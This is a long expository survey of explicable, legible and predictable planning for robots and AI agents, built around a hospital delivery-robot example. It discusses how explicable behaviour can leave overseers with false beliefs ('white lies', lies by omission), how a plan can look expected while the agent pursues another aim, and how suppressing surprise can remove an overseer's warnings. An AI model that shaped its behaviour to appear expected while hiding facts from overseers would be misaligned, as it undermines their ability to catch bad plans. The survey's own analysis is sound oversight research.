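# Explicable planning and the oversight of agents whose plans people cannot follow

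## Why an overseer may fail to follow a plan

Explicable planning is the study of how to make an artificial intelligence (AI) agent act the way the people watching it expect. It is part of automated planning, the branch of AI that builds programs to work out a course of action before taking it. Roboticists work on a related problem, designing arm and body movements that a bystander can understand at a glance. Whether the agent is a robot or software, a good plan can look wrong to the person responsible for it, who may then stop it or let it through without understanding it.

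### Plans, costs and two models

A planning program needs a description of its task. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) follows the usual convention and divides this description into five parts: a set of facts that can be true or false, the actions the agent can take, the starting situation, the goal, and the cost of each action. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and its effects are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting situation to the goal. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and it is optimal when no other plan costs less.

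Suppose a delivery robot has to carry a parcel from a hospital storeroom to a ward. The direct corridor takes ten moves, and a loop round the back of the building takes sixteen. The robot detects that someone has stacked crates in the corridor. Shifting them would count as fourteen extra moves, bringing the direct route to 24, so the robot takes the loop. Its supervisor is following it as a dot on a floor plan that doesn't show the crates, so to the supervisor the robot seems to have wasted six moves.

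The robot plans from its own description of the actions, their costs, the situation and the goal. This is the agent's model. The supervisor's beliefs about what that description contains are the observer's model. Here the two models differ only on whether the corridor is clear, and that is enough to make the best available plan look like a blunder. An observer is anyone who watches an agent or reads its plan and forms beliefs about it. An overseer, such as the supervisor, can also approve, correct or stop the agent.

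Kambhampati (2020), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, describes nearly the same problem in a search-and-rescue mission. The robot and its commander start with the same map. The robot then finds that debris blocks the shortest path, but the commander, who is elsewhere, does not know this. The robot can clear the debris and take the route the commander expects, or it can take the route that is now best and report that the shortest one is blocked. Planning researchers call this kind of report "model reconciliation". The agent keeps its plan and updates the observer's model with the facts that make the plan look right.

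Either choice requires the robot to have some idea of what the commander believes. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) starts from the premise that an agent generally cannot know the model an observer uses to explain it. The agent has to work from an estimate, which is a belief about the observer's beliefs about the agent (a second-order theory of mind). *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) distinguishes the observer's own picture of the task from the picture the observer uses to judge the agent. The hospital supervisor might have heard about the crates but assume that the robot has not. The supervisor would then expect the robot to drive into the corridor and get stuck, and would again be surprised by the sensible loop.

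### Missing facts, unknown goals and hard reasoning

The supervisor with the outdated floor plan is wrong about the world, but an observer can also be wrong about the agent. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the idea of an explicable plan, gives the example of a robot ordered to darken a room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving about, breaking the bulbs may be the easiest option, but an observer who doesn't know about the trouble may not understand the choice.

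Telling the people in the room about that trouble would help them understand the plan, but they still wouldn't welcome it. Their alarm at the broken glass is a response to a real defect in the robot's cost function, which leaves out something they care about. A designer who assumes that observers are surprised only because they lack knowledge would miss this defect.

In other cases the observer has the facts right but does not know the goal. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an office robot and a floor manager who thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail. If the best routes for both errands begin the same way, the manager cannot tell from the first several moves which errand the robot is on. Formally, the manager holds several candidate models of the robot, one for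 each goal the manager considers possible.

The hospital supervisor may fail to follow the robot's plan even with a floor plan that marks the crates, correct distances, and advance notice of the goal. If the robot has to deliver twelve parcels to twelve wards in one round, it could visit them in 479,001,600 orders, and the shortest route may begin by passing three wards without stopping. The supervisor can confirm that each leg of the trip is possible and still not understand why this order is better than the one that looks natural.

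*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats planning capability as a separate source of difficulty. The paper defines an agent's planning capability as a partial function from planning models to plans, meaning that the agent finds no plan for models beyond its competence. For a human planner, the function depends on how well the person understands the model and how much patience and effort they will spend on it. Two people with identical facts can therefore expect different plans, and more facts will not necessarily lead them to expect the same one.

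Most planning research deals with missing facts and unknown goals. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues surveyed the field in *Explicability?* (2018; published at the planning conference ICAPS in 2019) and found little work on how much an observer can compute. Almost every method assumed that the observer reasons perfectly. In their later book, Sreedharan and colleagues still describe that assumption as the general rule.

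The main exception is a formula that allows for some departure from the lowest-cost plan. *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018) supposes that an observer who knows the goal expects a plan of cost c with probability proportional to e^(−βc). A higher β means the observer expects the agent to keep more strictly to the lowest-cost plan. If the hospital supervisor considers only the corridor, with a cost of 10, and the loop, with a cost of 16, the loop has a probability of about 5 percent when β is 0.5 and about 35 percent when β is 0.1.

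But for any positive β, the formula makes the lowest-cost plan the most expected one. If that plan is a tour of twelve wards that no human would find in a week, the formula still treats it as the plan a human with the right facts is most likely to expect. The formula may suit an observer who sometimes overlooks small differences in cost, but it does not describe one for whom the planning problem is too hard.

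Very capable agents may make plans that more people cannot follow. In the closing chapter of their book, Sreedharan and colleagues consider AI systems that outperform people at almost all tasks. They suggest that explanation might then have a more modest aim, such as showing that a decision beats any alternative the person could come up with, and that it might require teaching the person new concepts first. In 2026, AI agents built on language models already work for long stretches on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The person who approves the result may not know facts that the agent learned along the way, and may also lack the skill to judge how the agent used them.

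### Explicable, legible and predictable behaviour

Chakraborti and colleagues wrote their survey because researchers were using a few terms in overlapping and sometimes conflicting senses. By their definitions, an explicable plan is close to what the observer expects, given a goal. Legible behaviour reduces the observer's doubt about which goal the agent is pursuing. Predictable behaviour reduces doubt about how the agent will finish, for an observer who already has the goal in mind.

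They illustrate the differences on small grids, and one such grid can show all three. A robot starts in the middle of the bottom row of a two-row grid. It moves one cell at a time, up, left or right, and never revisits a cell. Each move adds one to the length of its path. Doors A and B are both in the top row, A two columns to the right of the robot's starting column and B two columns to the left. The robot is going to door A, and the observer expects it to take a shortest path to whichever door it is going to.

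| Path to door A | Cost | Explicable as a whole? | Goal clear after the first move? | Rest foreseeable after the first move, if the observer knows the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, right, right | 3 | Yes | No, door B fits equally well | Yes, one shortest way remains |
| Right, right, up | 3 | Yes | Yes, the move leads away from door B | No, two shortest ways remain |
| Right, right, right, up, left | 5 | No | Yes, if A and B are the only candidates | No, only after the third move |

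The path that starts upward is explicable and predictable but not legible, while the path along the bottom row is explicable and legible but not predictable at the start. The longest path overshoots the door and doubles back. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot might prefer this detour because its arm sticks out and could hit a wall on the direct route. An observer who has not thought about the arm sees two wasted moves and finds the plan inexplicable, but after the third move can predict exactly how it ends.

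Under older definitions of legibility, the overshoot would still count as legible, because the observer can choose only between door A and door B, and A remains more likely. In their 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues object that a real observer would start to suspect something else, such as an errand they had not considered. Their observer assigns a small probability to the hypothesis that none of the models in mind is right, and a sufficiently odd path raises that probability. A badly inexplicable plan is therefore also illegible on this account, which seems closer to how people react when a machine does something bizarre.

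Roboticists and planning researchers use "predictable" differently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, call motion predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. This is close to what planning researchers call "explicable". All three shortest paths to door A are equally predictable in the roboticists' sense.

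Fisac and colleagues measure how well an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions can infer the remaining ones. When t is one, the path that starts upward does best. The first actions may even look irrational. In one of their examples, a robot has to visit five targets. The most efficient tour begins at target 5, but it leaves the observer unsure of the order of targets 1, 2 and 3. If the robot begins at target 1 instead, the observer can easily guess that it will continue to 2, 3, 4 and 5. When t is zero, the measure is how easily an observer can guess the whole plan from the goal alone, which is the roboticists' idea of predictability. Zhang and colleagues had used "predictability" differently, for how easily an observer can name the next subtask.

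### Three questions about the demand

Anyone who wants to require such behaviour of an agent has to ask what would be lost, whether the requirement would encourage deception, and whether it would help an overseer catch bad plans.

If the hospital requires its robot to do what the supervisor expects, the robot moves the crates and drives down the corridor at a cost of 24, compared with 16 for the loop. The price of explicability is the cost of the explicable plan divided by the cost of the agent's best plan, with both costs calculated using the agent's model. Here it is 24/16, or 1.5. A short message about the crates would probably have had a lower cost, but the supervisor would need time to read it and the knowledge to understand it.

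The supervisor who watched the dot go straight down the corridor also goes on believing that the corridor was clear all morning, and never learns that someone is stacking crates in it. Sreedharan and colleagues concede in the 2021 paper that explicable behaviour can reinforce false beliefs about an agent in this way, and suggest that it could be called a white lie. They also describe a milder version, which they call a lie by omission, in which the agent picks whichever of its optimal plans is closest to what the observer expects.

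An overseer's approval of a plan may or may not rest on understanding it. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a plan can be explicable while the agent is really doing something else, as long as it achieves the expected goal in the process. The work they surveyed assumes a passive observer, so it leaves open whether a person with the power to stop the agent would stop the right plans. When the robot takes the loop, a puzzled supervisor can call and ask why, but a robot that always does the expected thing gives nobody a reason to call. Surprise is one of the few warnings an overseer gets, so anyone who designs an agent to avoid causing it needs evidence that the design removes false alarms without also removing true ones.

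## Generating plans that match what a person expects

To make the hospital robot do what its supervisor expects, a designer has to give it an estimate of those expectations and a rule for weighing them against cost. Zhang and colleagues wrote the rule as a sum. From all the plans it can carry out, the agent picks the one with the lowest value of

cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan the observer expects

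The designer chooses α. Suppose the loop round the building is at distance 1 from what the supervisor expects and the corridor is at distance 0. The loop then totals 16 + α, and the corridor totals 24, including the crates, so the robot takes the corridor only when α is above 8.

The distance is the difficult term because the robot has no direct access to the plan the supervisor has in mind. Zhang and colleagues trained a program on people's judgements about which actions make sense, without trying to describe the beliefs behind those judgements. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) represents the beliefs as a second planning model and measures how far the robot's plan is from the plans this model produces. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues call the two approaches "model-free" and "model-based".

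### Learning which actions make sense

Zhang and colleagues assume that people understand a plan by sorting its actions into larger tasks. In their example, a rover has to put a resource into a storage area and observe two marked places, and an observer can label each action "collect", "store" or "observe". The rover drives to a resource and loads it, which the observer labels "collect". The observer then expects a trip to the storage area, but the rover heads another way, which could be the start of an observation. When the rover then drives straight back to where it was, the observer can't match the move to any task and leaves it unlabeled. The plan's explicability score, from 0 to 1, is the share of its actions that have at least one label.

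The team trained a conditional random field to score plans that nobody has labelled. This statistical model labels the items in a sequence while taking neighbouring labels into account. Its inputs can include the description of each action, the facts that hold after it, how smoothly the robot moves and how close it comes to a person. A planner can use the predicted scores to choose among finished plans or to guide its search while building one.

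The team first tested this in simulation, using a fixed rule instead of human labellers. The rover had extra places to visit that the imagined observer didn't know about, so it often seemed to wander. After training on 1,000 plans, the program generally predicted scores between 50 and 150 percent of the true ones. That is a wide margin for a score that cannot exceed 1, but the predictions were accurate enough to guide the planner. When the planner favoured plans whose next task was easy to name, explicability also rose, and the plans were 0.4 to 12 percent longer across six trials.

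The test with people used a robot arm that builds towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took the robot more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones. The robot could tell them apart by their markers, so it sometimes took extra steps with light blocks to avoid lifting a heavy one. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight problems and labelled every action. The average explicability score was 0.98 for plans from the new method and 0.78 for the least-effort plans. The same people also rated how comprehensible each plan was from 1 to 10, and the averages were 9.65 and 6.92. Zhang and colleagues had picked problems where the least-effort plan was likely to look odd, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

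Learning from labels doesn't require the observer to be a good planner. If people lose track of a plan after six steps, their labels will reflect that. The weakness is the supply of labels. The training set for the block problems had about 15,000 samples, but they came from renaming the blocks in plans for just 23 problems, which teaches the program to ignore names and adds no new kind of plan. An agent that is much better at a task than its observers will presumably come up with plans unlike any that people have labelled, and the program will have little data on which to base predictions about them.

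### Measuring distance from the expected plan

Kulkarni and colleagues begin with a passenger in a self-driving car. The car can sense and steer better than a person, so its best lane change may be a few sharp, exact moves. The passenger imagines making those moves as the driver and finds them reckless. If the designer can write down how the passenger thinks the car works, a planner can compute the plan the passenger expects. That plan may be impossible or very inefficient under the car's own model, so the planner searches among plans the car can execute, using the passenger's model as a guide.

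The method treats the lowest-cost plans in the observer's model as the expected plans. It then finds the one nearest to the agent's plan and compares the two in three ways.

The action distance looks at which actions the plans contain. If A is the set of distinct actions in the agent's plan and A′ the set in the expected plan, then

δ_A = 1 − |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|

This is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they share nothing. It ignores order and repetition.

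The causal-link distance applies the same formula to sets of links. A link consists of an action, a fact it made true, and the next action, which needed that fact. Two plans with similar actions can differ on this measure if the actions depend on one another in different ways.

The state-sequence distance follows the situation step by step. If the longer plan has n actions and the shorter one n′, then

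δ_S = (1/n) × [d(s₁, s′₁) + … + d(s_n′, s′_n′) + (n − n′)]

Here s_k and s′_k are the sets of facts that hold after action k in each plan. As before, d is one minus the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either set. Each step that the shorter plan lacks counts as a full difference of 1.

A lane change shows why one measure isn't enough. In this driving model, the car changes lanes with three "squeezes" to the left. The agent plans to squeeze three times and then switch on the left signal, while the observer expects the signal first. Both plans use the same set of actions, so the action distance is 0, even though the order matters to drivers behind the car. The state-sequence distance detects this difference. The table describes each state by the car's position and its signal.

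| After action | Signal last | Signal first | Difference d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One third across, signal off | Old lane, signal on | 1 |
| 2 | Two thirds across, signal off | One third across, signal on | 1 |
| 3 | New lane, signal off | Two thirds across, signal on | 1 |
| 4 | New lane, signal on | New lane, signal on | 0 |

The average over four steps is 0.75. The causal-link distance depends on the observer's model. If that model makes the signal a precondition for the first squeeze, the expected plan has three links and the agent's plan has two of them, so the distance is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

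The state-sequence distance is also flawed, because a plan that runs one step behind the expected one can differ from it at nearly every step, even when no human would mind the delay. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore used people's judgements to determine how much each distance matters. They asked people to mark every action in a set of plans as explicable or not, took the share of explicable actions as the plan's score, and fitted a regression that predicts this score from the three distances. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, fitted best.

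A planner can now look for plans with high predicted scores. Kulkarni and colleagues built theirs, which they call "reconciliation search", on an existing planning program. Their planner keeps a list of unfinished plans and always extends the one with the best predicted score. It predicts each score by comparing the unfinished plan with a plan that reaches the same state in the observer's model. It drops any extension whose cost would exceed a preset limit. When a plan reaches the goal, the planner stores it and keeps searching.

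The search has to keep going because an explicability score can rise or fall as a plan grows. If no action has a negative cost, extending a plan never lowers its cost, so a planner minimizing cost can often show that no unfinished plan on its list will beat the one it has found. Explicability scores don't allow this. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. Only the last action doesn't make sense, and it lowers the score from 1 to 2/3. The score can also rise. Suppose the planner has finished a plan in which three of four actions make sense, for a score of 0.75, and has an unfinished plan in which one of two does, for a score of 0.5. If four sensible actions complete the second plan, its score rises to 5/6, or about 0.83. The search therefore continues until it has found every loop-free plan within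 the cost limit or has run out of states to explore, which could take a very long time on large problems.

Kulkarni and colleagues define an explicable plan as one that minimises cost and distance together, but their search caps cost instead of minimising it. In the car tests, they set the cap high to include the most explicable plans, which may explain some of the extra cost they found.

### What the car and delivery studies found

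For the car, the researchers wrote 40 training plans covering 16 problems. Nineteen licensed drivers judged eight plans each and a twentieth judged seven, which gave 159 training samples. The drivers also answered eight questions about how a self-driving car should behave, and the researchers built the observer's model from the majority answers. For instance, all 20 wanted the car to signal before changing lanes, and 16 wanted it to stay in the centre of its lane at other times.

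The random forest had an R² of 0.90, meaning that it accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the drivers' scores. A simple linear method had an R² of 0.54. These figures describe the fit after training, and a random forest can fit a small sample closely without predicting new cases well. A later test with 13 new problems is more informative. Ten test subjects scored the plans, and the explicable plan had a higher average score than the lowest-cost plan for every problem.

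The explicable plan cost more on seven of the 13 problems and the same on the other six. The lane change shows how a plan can become more explicable at no extra cost. If every action has the same cost, signalling first and signalling last give plans with equal total cost, so a planner that minimizes only cost has no basis for choosing the sensible order.

The second study used a delivery robot that carries parcels, electronic devices and drinks on a tray. The most efficient way to deliver a cup and a device is to take them together, but the cup may tip over and soak the device, so the observer's model penalized the combined trip. Two people labelled each training plan, which produced only 40 samples, and the random forest reached an R² of 0.75. Nine people then judged plans for eight new problems and preferred the explicable ones, which were less efficient whenever a drink was involved because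 the robot had to make separate trips. They gave the lowest scores to plans in which the robot stacked cups on devices.

Those extra trips did more than humour people. As with the broken light bulbs, the robot's cost function left out something people rightly worried about, in this case spills, and matching their expectations happened to correct for it. But the method would have adjusted the robot's plans just as much for an observer whose worry was groundless, because the three distances don't distinguish justified worries from groundless ones.

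Both studies are small. They show that a planner can find plans that people judge more sensible in two simple settings where the researchers had a good idea of what people would object to. The participants watched simulations or looked at pictures and marked actions. They did not have to catch an error or decide whether to stop anything.

### Expectations as probabilities

A distance measure depends only on how far the agent's plan is from the nearest expected plan, not on what else the agent could have done. In their 2021 paper, Sreedharan and colleagues replace the distance with a probability. They give the observer a set of explicit models of the agent and a further hypothesis, M₀, that none of those models is right. Under M₀, every possible behaviour is equally likely, as if the agent acted at random. A plan's explicability is the total probability that the observer assigns to the explicit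 models after seeing the plan.

The hospital can supply some numbers. Let the supervisor have one explicit model, in which the corridor is clear, and hold it with 90 percent confidence, leaving 10 percent for M₀. There are ten possible routes: the corridor at a cost of 10, the loop at 16 and eight silly routes at 30. Under the explicit model, the exponential formula from the previous section, with β at 0.5, gives the loop a probability of about 0.047. Under M₀, every route has a probability of 0.1. After the robot takes the loop, the supervisor's confidence in the explicit model is

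(0.9 × 0.047) / (0.9 × 0.047 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81

It would be 0.99 after the corridor and about 0.004 after one of the silly routes. The supervisor finds the loop a bit strange, but a silly route suggests that something has gone wrong.

Now suppose that five of the eight silly routes are instead decent short cuts with a cost of 12. The loop is no further from the best route than before, so a distance based on cost would not change, but the loop's explicability falls from 0.81 to about 0.61. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that it should fall, because an observer has more reason to be surprised when the agent has passed up many better options.

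The earlier definitions are special cases of this formulation. If the observer has a single explicit model and expects only its lowest-cost plans, a plan is either explicable or not. If the observer uses the exponential formula, explicability depends on how much the plan's cost exceeds that of the best plan. The formulation also allows an observer to find a plan explicable while unsure of the agent's goal. For example, the floor manager can find the office robot's route perfectly explicable without being able to tell whether it is on a coffee run or a mail run.

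Sreedharan and colleagues had done only preliminary user studies of these properties and left wider validation for later. The framework gives a persuasive account of what surprise should depend on, but people's actual surprise may not follow it. Whether it does may depend on how easily they can think of the alternatives.

### When expectations change along the way

An observer learns from watching a plan unfold. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) gives the example of a person who sees a robot fly for the first time and from then on expects it to fly when flying would help. The paper's method keeps a probability for each model the observer might hold and updates these probabilities after every action. At each step, it calculates the probability that the robot's next action begins a plan the observer would expect at that moment. The average over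 all the steps is the plan's active explicability.

The researchers tested the idea on 60 people recruited online, showing each of three taxi schedules to 20 of them. The taxi had to collect four guests shown on a map and drive each to a convention centre. Distant guests paid double. The researchers told participants it was early morning, to suggest light traffic, but the traffic was actually heavy. Participants saw the schedule one guest at a time and, after each one, said what they thought the traffic was like.

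| Schedule | Guests, in order | Payoff | Active explicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest payoff | Near-ish G, near C, distant B, near F | 5.2 | 0.123 |
| Matches the initial expectation | Four distant guests: G, B, A, H | −2.4 | 0.161 |
| Allows for changing expectations | G, then three near guests: C, D, E | 4.2 | 0.143 |

The schedule that matched people's initial expectation lost money and left them believing that the roads were clear. The best-paying schedule switched between near and distant guests, and people drew mixed conclusions from it. The active schedule gave up one unit of payoff, and its run of nearby guests led people to conclude that traffic was heavy. People who saw the active schedule also reported a lower workload than those who saw the best-paying one (p = 0.016). The difference from the schedule that matched the initial expectation (p = 0.064) is significant only at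 the paper's lenient threshold of 0.10.

This result is encouraging because the agent stays understandable by gradually correcting the observer instead of deferring to a mistake. But the researchers asked about traffic after every guest, which probably made people think harder about traffic than they would have otherwise. Observers also had only one thing to be wrong about. In everyday work, an odd action could have many explanations, and an observer might settle on the wrong one.

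### Agents that learn by trial and error

All these methods assume an agent that plans from a written model. Many agents instead get their skills from reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score, or reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Gong and Zhang (2022), in *Explicable Policy Search*, extend explicability to such agents. Training maximises

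expected reward − λ × D(agent's behaviour, expected behaviour)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and λ sets how much expectations count.

The distribution of expected behaviour depends on what the observer wants the agent to do and on how the observer thinks the world responds. Learning both separately would take a lot of data. Gong and Zhang instead show people pairs of short clips, ask which is more expected, and fit a single "surrogate reward" to the answers. They prove that this one function can contain all the information the training needs. For each step, it equals the log of the probability the observer would give to the action plus the log of the probability the observer would give to what happens next.

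In one simulated task, the imagined observer believed that the agent would slip on ice and cope well with sand, but the agent handled ice well and got stuck in sand. The trained agent ignored the expectation and crossed the ice. When the researchers made the sand passable but slow, the agent took the sandy route that the observer expected, for an average reward of 92.4, compared with 93.3 for an agent trained on reward alone. The researchers tuned λ by hand, so the agent's sensible switch between routes depends partly on the value they chose.

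They also ran a driving study set on a sleety motorway, where the car in front suddenly slows down. Of the 14 people whose comparisons they used for training, 12 wrongly expected the brakes to work well on the slippery road. An agent trained on reward alone steered straight into the next lane, the most effective response. An agent trained only on people's expectations braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close to the car in front. An agent trained with the combined method braked first and then changed lanes. Eleven new people gave it an average of 7.6 out of 10.

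Of the other two agents, the one that nearly hit the car scored 5.9 and the one that steered away scored 5.0. With 11 raters that difference could easily be chance, but the raters did not mark the dangerous behaviour down. A designer can use their ratings to judge how reasonable a manoeuvre looks, but should not use them to measure safety. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, treat safety as a separate concern and try to minimise risk both while the agent learns to behave explicably and afterwards.

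Combining an observer's beliefs and wishes into one surrogate reward requires less data, but it loses a distinction that an overseer needs. A clip may look wrong because the observer misjudges the brakes, or because the observer has a good reason to dislike the manoeuvre. A designer would want to correct the observer's belief in the first case and the agent in the second, but the surrogate reward shows only that the clip was unexpected.

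### How well a designer can know the observer

Kulkarni and colleagues justify writing down the observer's model by pointing to places with settled norms, such as factories and households. But the 20 drivers who answered their questionnaire did not agree on every norm. They were unanimous about signalling before a lane change, but split 11 to 9 on two of the eight questions, including whether the car should signal as soon as it begins to drift from the centre of its lane. The researchers left those two questions out of the model and used the majority opinion on the other six. Quite possibly no single driver held all of those opinions, so a planner that matches the model may still surprise the person in the car.

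The observer's model also has to use the same terms as the agent's. Before they could compare plans, Kulkarni and colleagues had to match by hand the actions that had different names in the two models, and both models described the road with the same facts. Their search assumes that the observer's model can reach every state that the agent reaches, which is a serious restriction for a capable agent. If the observer doesn't know that a robot can fly, the observer's model has no plan that ends on the roof, so the search has nothing to compare the robot's plan with.

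Using probabilities only partly solves the problem. Hanni and Zhang's method doesn't require knowing which model the observer holds, but they acknowledge that it fails unless the true model and the observer's are both on a list the designer has drawn up. That list doubles in length with each point of possible misunderstanding. Four points gave 16 models in their block-stacking test, and twenty would give more than a million. In the preface to their book, Sreedharan and colleagues note that many systems trained on data develop internal representations that may not translate into human vocabulary. It is hard to write such a system's model in the observer's terms, let alone list the ways an observer might get it wrong.

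Learning from labels avoids most of this. Zhang and colleagues point out that an observer might think only that the rover is "collecting", without caring which resource, and their program can work with judgements at that level. But someone still has to choose the labels and gather the judgements. More recently, *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* replaces labels with a formula that assumes a rational observer, but it lists as an open question whether that assumption captures human judgement when people work with robots.

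A robot could describe its plan to a language model and ask whether a person would find it strange. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with GPT-4 on 20 situations, covering explicable, legible, predictable and deliberately ambiguous behaviour in five settings. They also asked 100 people the same questions. On plain descriptions, GPT-4's answers did not differ significantly from people's, although a comparison of 20 cases would detect only a large difference. The researchers then added a sentence saying that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the right answer. GPT-4 got 19 of the 20 wrong. When 20 other people watched a video of one of the situations with the robot blurred out, 75 percent chose "can't say".

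That was GPT-4 as of September 2023, and much stronger models have replaced it. The test is still good because it checks whether the answers depend on what the observer knows. A useful stand-in must set aside what it has just read about the crates and report that the hospital loop would puzzle the supervisor. A stronger model might also fail in a new way, by overestimating how many people can follow a twelve-ward route that it follows easily.

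Studies of related tasks suggest limits on how far language models can stand in for human judges. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) had five language models fill in questionnaires about encounters between people and robots, and concluded from 1,522 evaluations that the models' ratings alone were probably insufficient. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) found that language models could tell that no explanation was worse than some explanation, but that their judgements differed significantly from people's on most measures.

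*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) studied explanations of why a system recommends a product or film, and found that larger models' ratings agreed more closely with people's. But the human raters disagreed with one another substantially more than the models did, so a designer who polled several models could underestimate how much observers' expectations vary. Both people and models gave higher ratings to explanations that were longer and harder to read. If ratings of plans work the same way, a planner trained on them could learn to produce plans that impress people more than they inform them.

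## Robot motion that shows its goal early

The planners in the previous section are mostly designed to match the expectations of an observer who knows the robot's goal. A supervisor who doesn't know the goal needs early signs of where the robot is heading. Suppose the hospital robot enters an open hall with two doors in the far wall, one to a ward and one to the laundry. If it is taking clean dressings to the laundry, the supervisor would want to know in time to stop it.

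In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa showed how a robot can compute motion that reveals its goal early. Their 2014 paper combines this method with experiments on whether people read the motion as intended. Much of the later work on legible motion uses their formulas or close variants.

### How an observer infers a goal from movement

Dragan and Srinivasa start from psychology research, some of it on infants, which suggests that people assume a moving agent has a goal and expect it to get there efficiently. An observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it by considering how efficient the movement so far would be for each possible goal.

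To turn this into a formula, they assume that the observer expects a path with probability proportional to e^(−cost). If the robot's goal is G, the probability of seeing it set off along a certain path is the total probability of all complete paths to G that begin that way, divided by the total for all paths to G. Adding up so many paths is hard, so they approximate each total using only its cheapest path. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

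P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

S is the starting point, Q is where the robot is now, and C is the cost of its path from S to Q. V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the lowest cost from S. P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio of the two exponentials depends on how much more the lowest-cost trip to G that includes the path so far costs than the lowest-cost trip overall. It is 1 if there is no extra cost, and it shrinks as the extra cost grows.

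Put the hospital robot at (0, 0), the ward door at (1, 4) and the laundry door at (−1, 4), with distances in metres and path length as the cost. The robot is going to the ward, and the supervisor thinks beforehand that the doors are equally likely. Halfway along the direct path, at (0.5, 2), the robot is 2.06 metres from the ward door and 2.50 metres from the laundry door. The formula gives the ward a probability of

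e^(−2.06) / (e^(−2.06) + e^(−2.50)) ≈ 0.61

Halfway through the trip, the supervisor can do little better than guess where the robot is going. If the robot swings out through (1.5, 2) instead, it is still 2.06 metres from the ward door at that point, but 3.20 metres from the laundry door. The probability that it is going to the ward rises to 0.76. The whole path is 4.56 metres long instead of 4.12, about 11 percent longer.

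The detour has brought the robot no closer to the ward, so it helps only by making the laundry a less plausible destination. In *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to make a goal easier to infer. A robot can move as people would expect for its true goal, or in a way they would not expect for any other goal. When two goals are close together, the first way doesn't help much, because the expected paths to both look alike.

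### Scoring a path and improving it

A supervisor gains more from a sign at the start of a trip than from one at the end. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore score a path by the average probability of the true goal, G*, with more weight on early moments:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A typical choice for the weight f(t) is T − t, where T is the trip's duration. The table applies this weight to the two paths across the hall at four moments, assuming the robot spends half its time on each half of the path.

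| Moment | Weight | Probability of the ward, direct path | Probability of the ward, path through (1.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One quarter | 3 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Halfway | 2 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Weighted average | | 0.56 | 0.62 |

To find a better path, the robot starts with the most efficient one, stored as a list of points. It calculates which small shift of each point would raise the score fastest, moves the points slightly in those directions while keeping the path smooth, and repeats. In a scene like the hall, the path bulges further from the wrong goal with each repetition. Nobody programmed the robot to exaggerate its motion this way. Dragan notes in the 2015 thesis *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that exaggeration is one of Disney's twelve principles of animation.

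A robot has to bend its path more when the goals are closer together or the trip is shorter. If the hall were twice as large in every direction, the probability that the robot is going to the ward would already be 0.71 halfway along the direct path. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, because a swing to either side would suggest one of the others.

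In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the optimiser pushes the path closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect, because that side distinguishes the goals. The observer may learn the robot's goal sooner but also start to worry that it will hit something.

### Why exaggeration needs a limit

The cost of the path so far, C, appears in the formula for every goal, so it cancels out when Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities therefore depend only on where the robot is now, however indirect its route. If the robot in the hall went to (10, 2), far off to the right, instead of to the halfway point on the direct path to the ward, it would travel nearly five times as far. Yet the formula would give the ward a probability of 0.88 at (10, 2), compared with 0.61 at the halfway point.

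With path length as the cost, the probability that the robot's goal is the ward can never exceed 0.88, because the doors are 2 metres apart and the remaining distances to them can never differ by more than that. Dragan and Srinivasa's own examples use a cost based on the square of the robot's speed, which sets no such limit. They prove that in a simple scene with two goals, the optimiser keeps improving the path forever by pushing it outward.

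A real supervisor would eventually conclude that the robot had broken down or was going somewhere else. Sreedharan and colleagues' later hypothesis that none of the observer's models is right can represent this suspicion. Suppose the supervisor also considers "neither door" and gives it a fixed weight of 0.05, where a door has a weight of 1 if the robot has approached it as efficiently as possible. The cost of the path so far no longer cancels out, because it lowers the weights of the doors but not the weight of "neither door".

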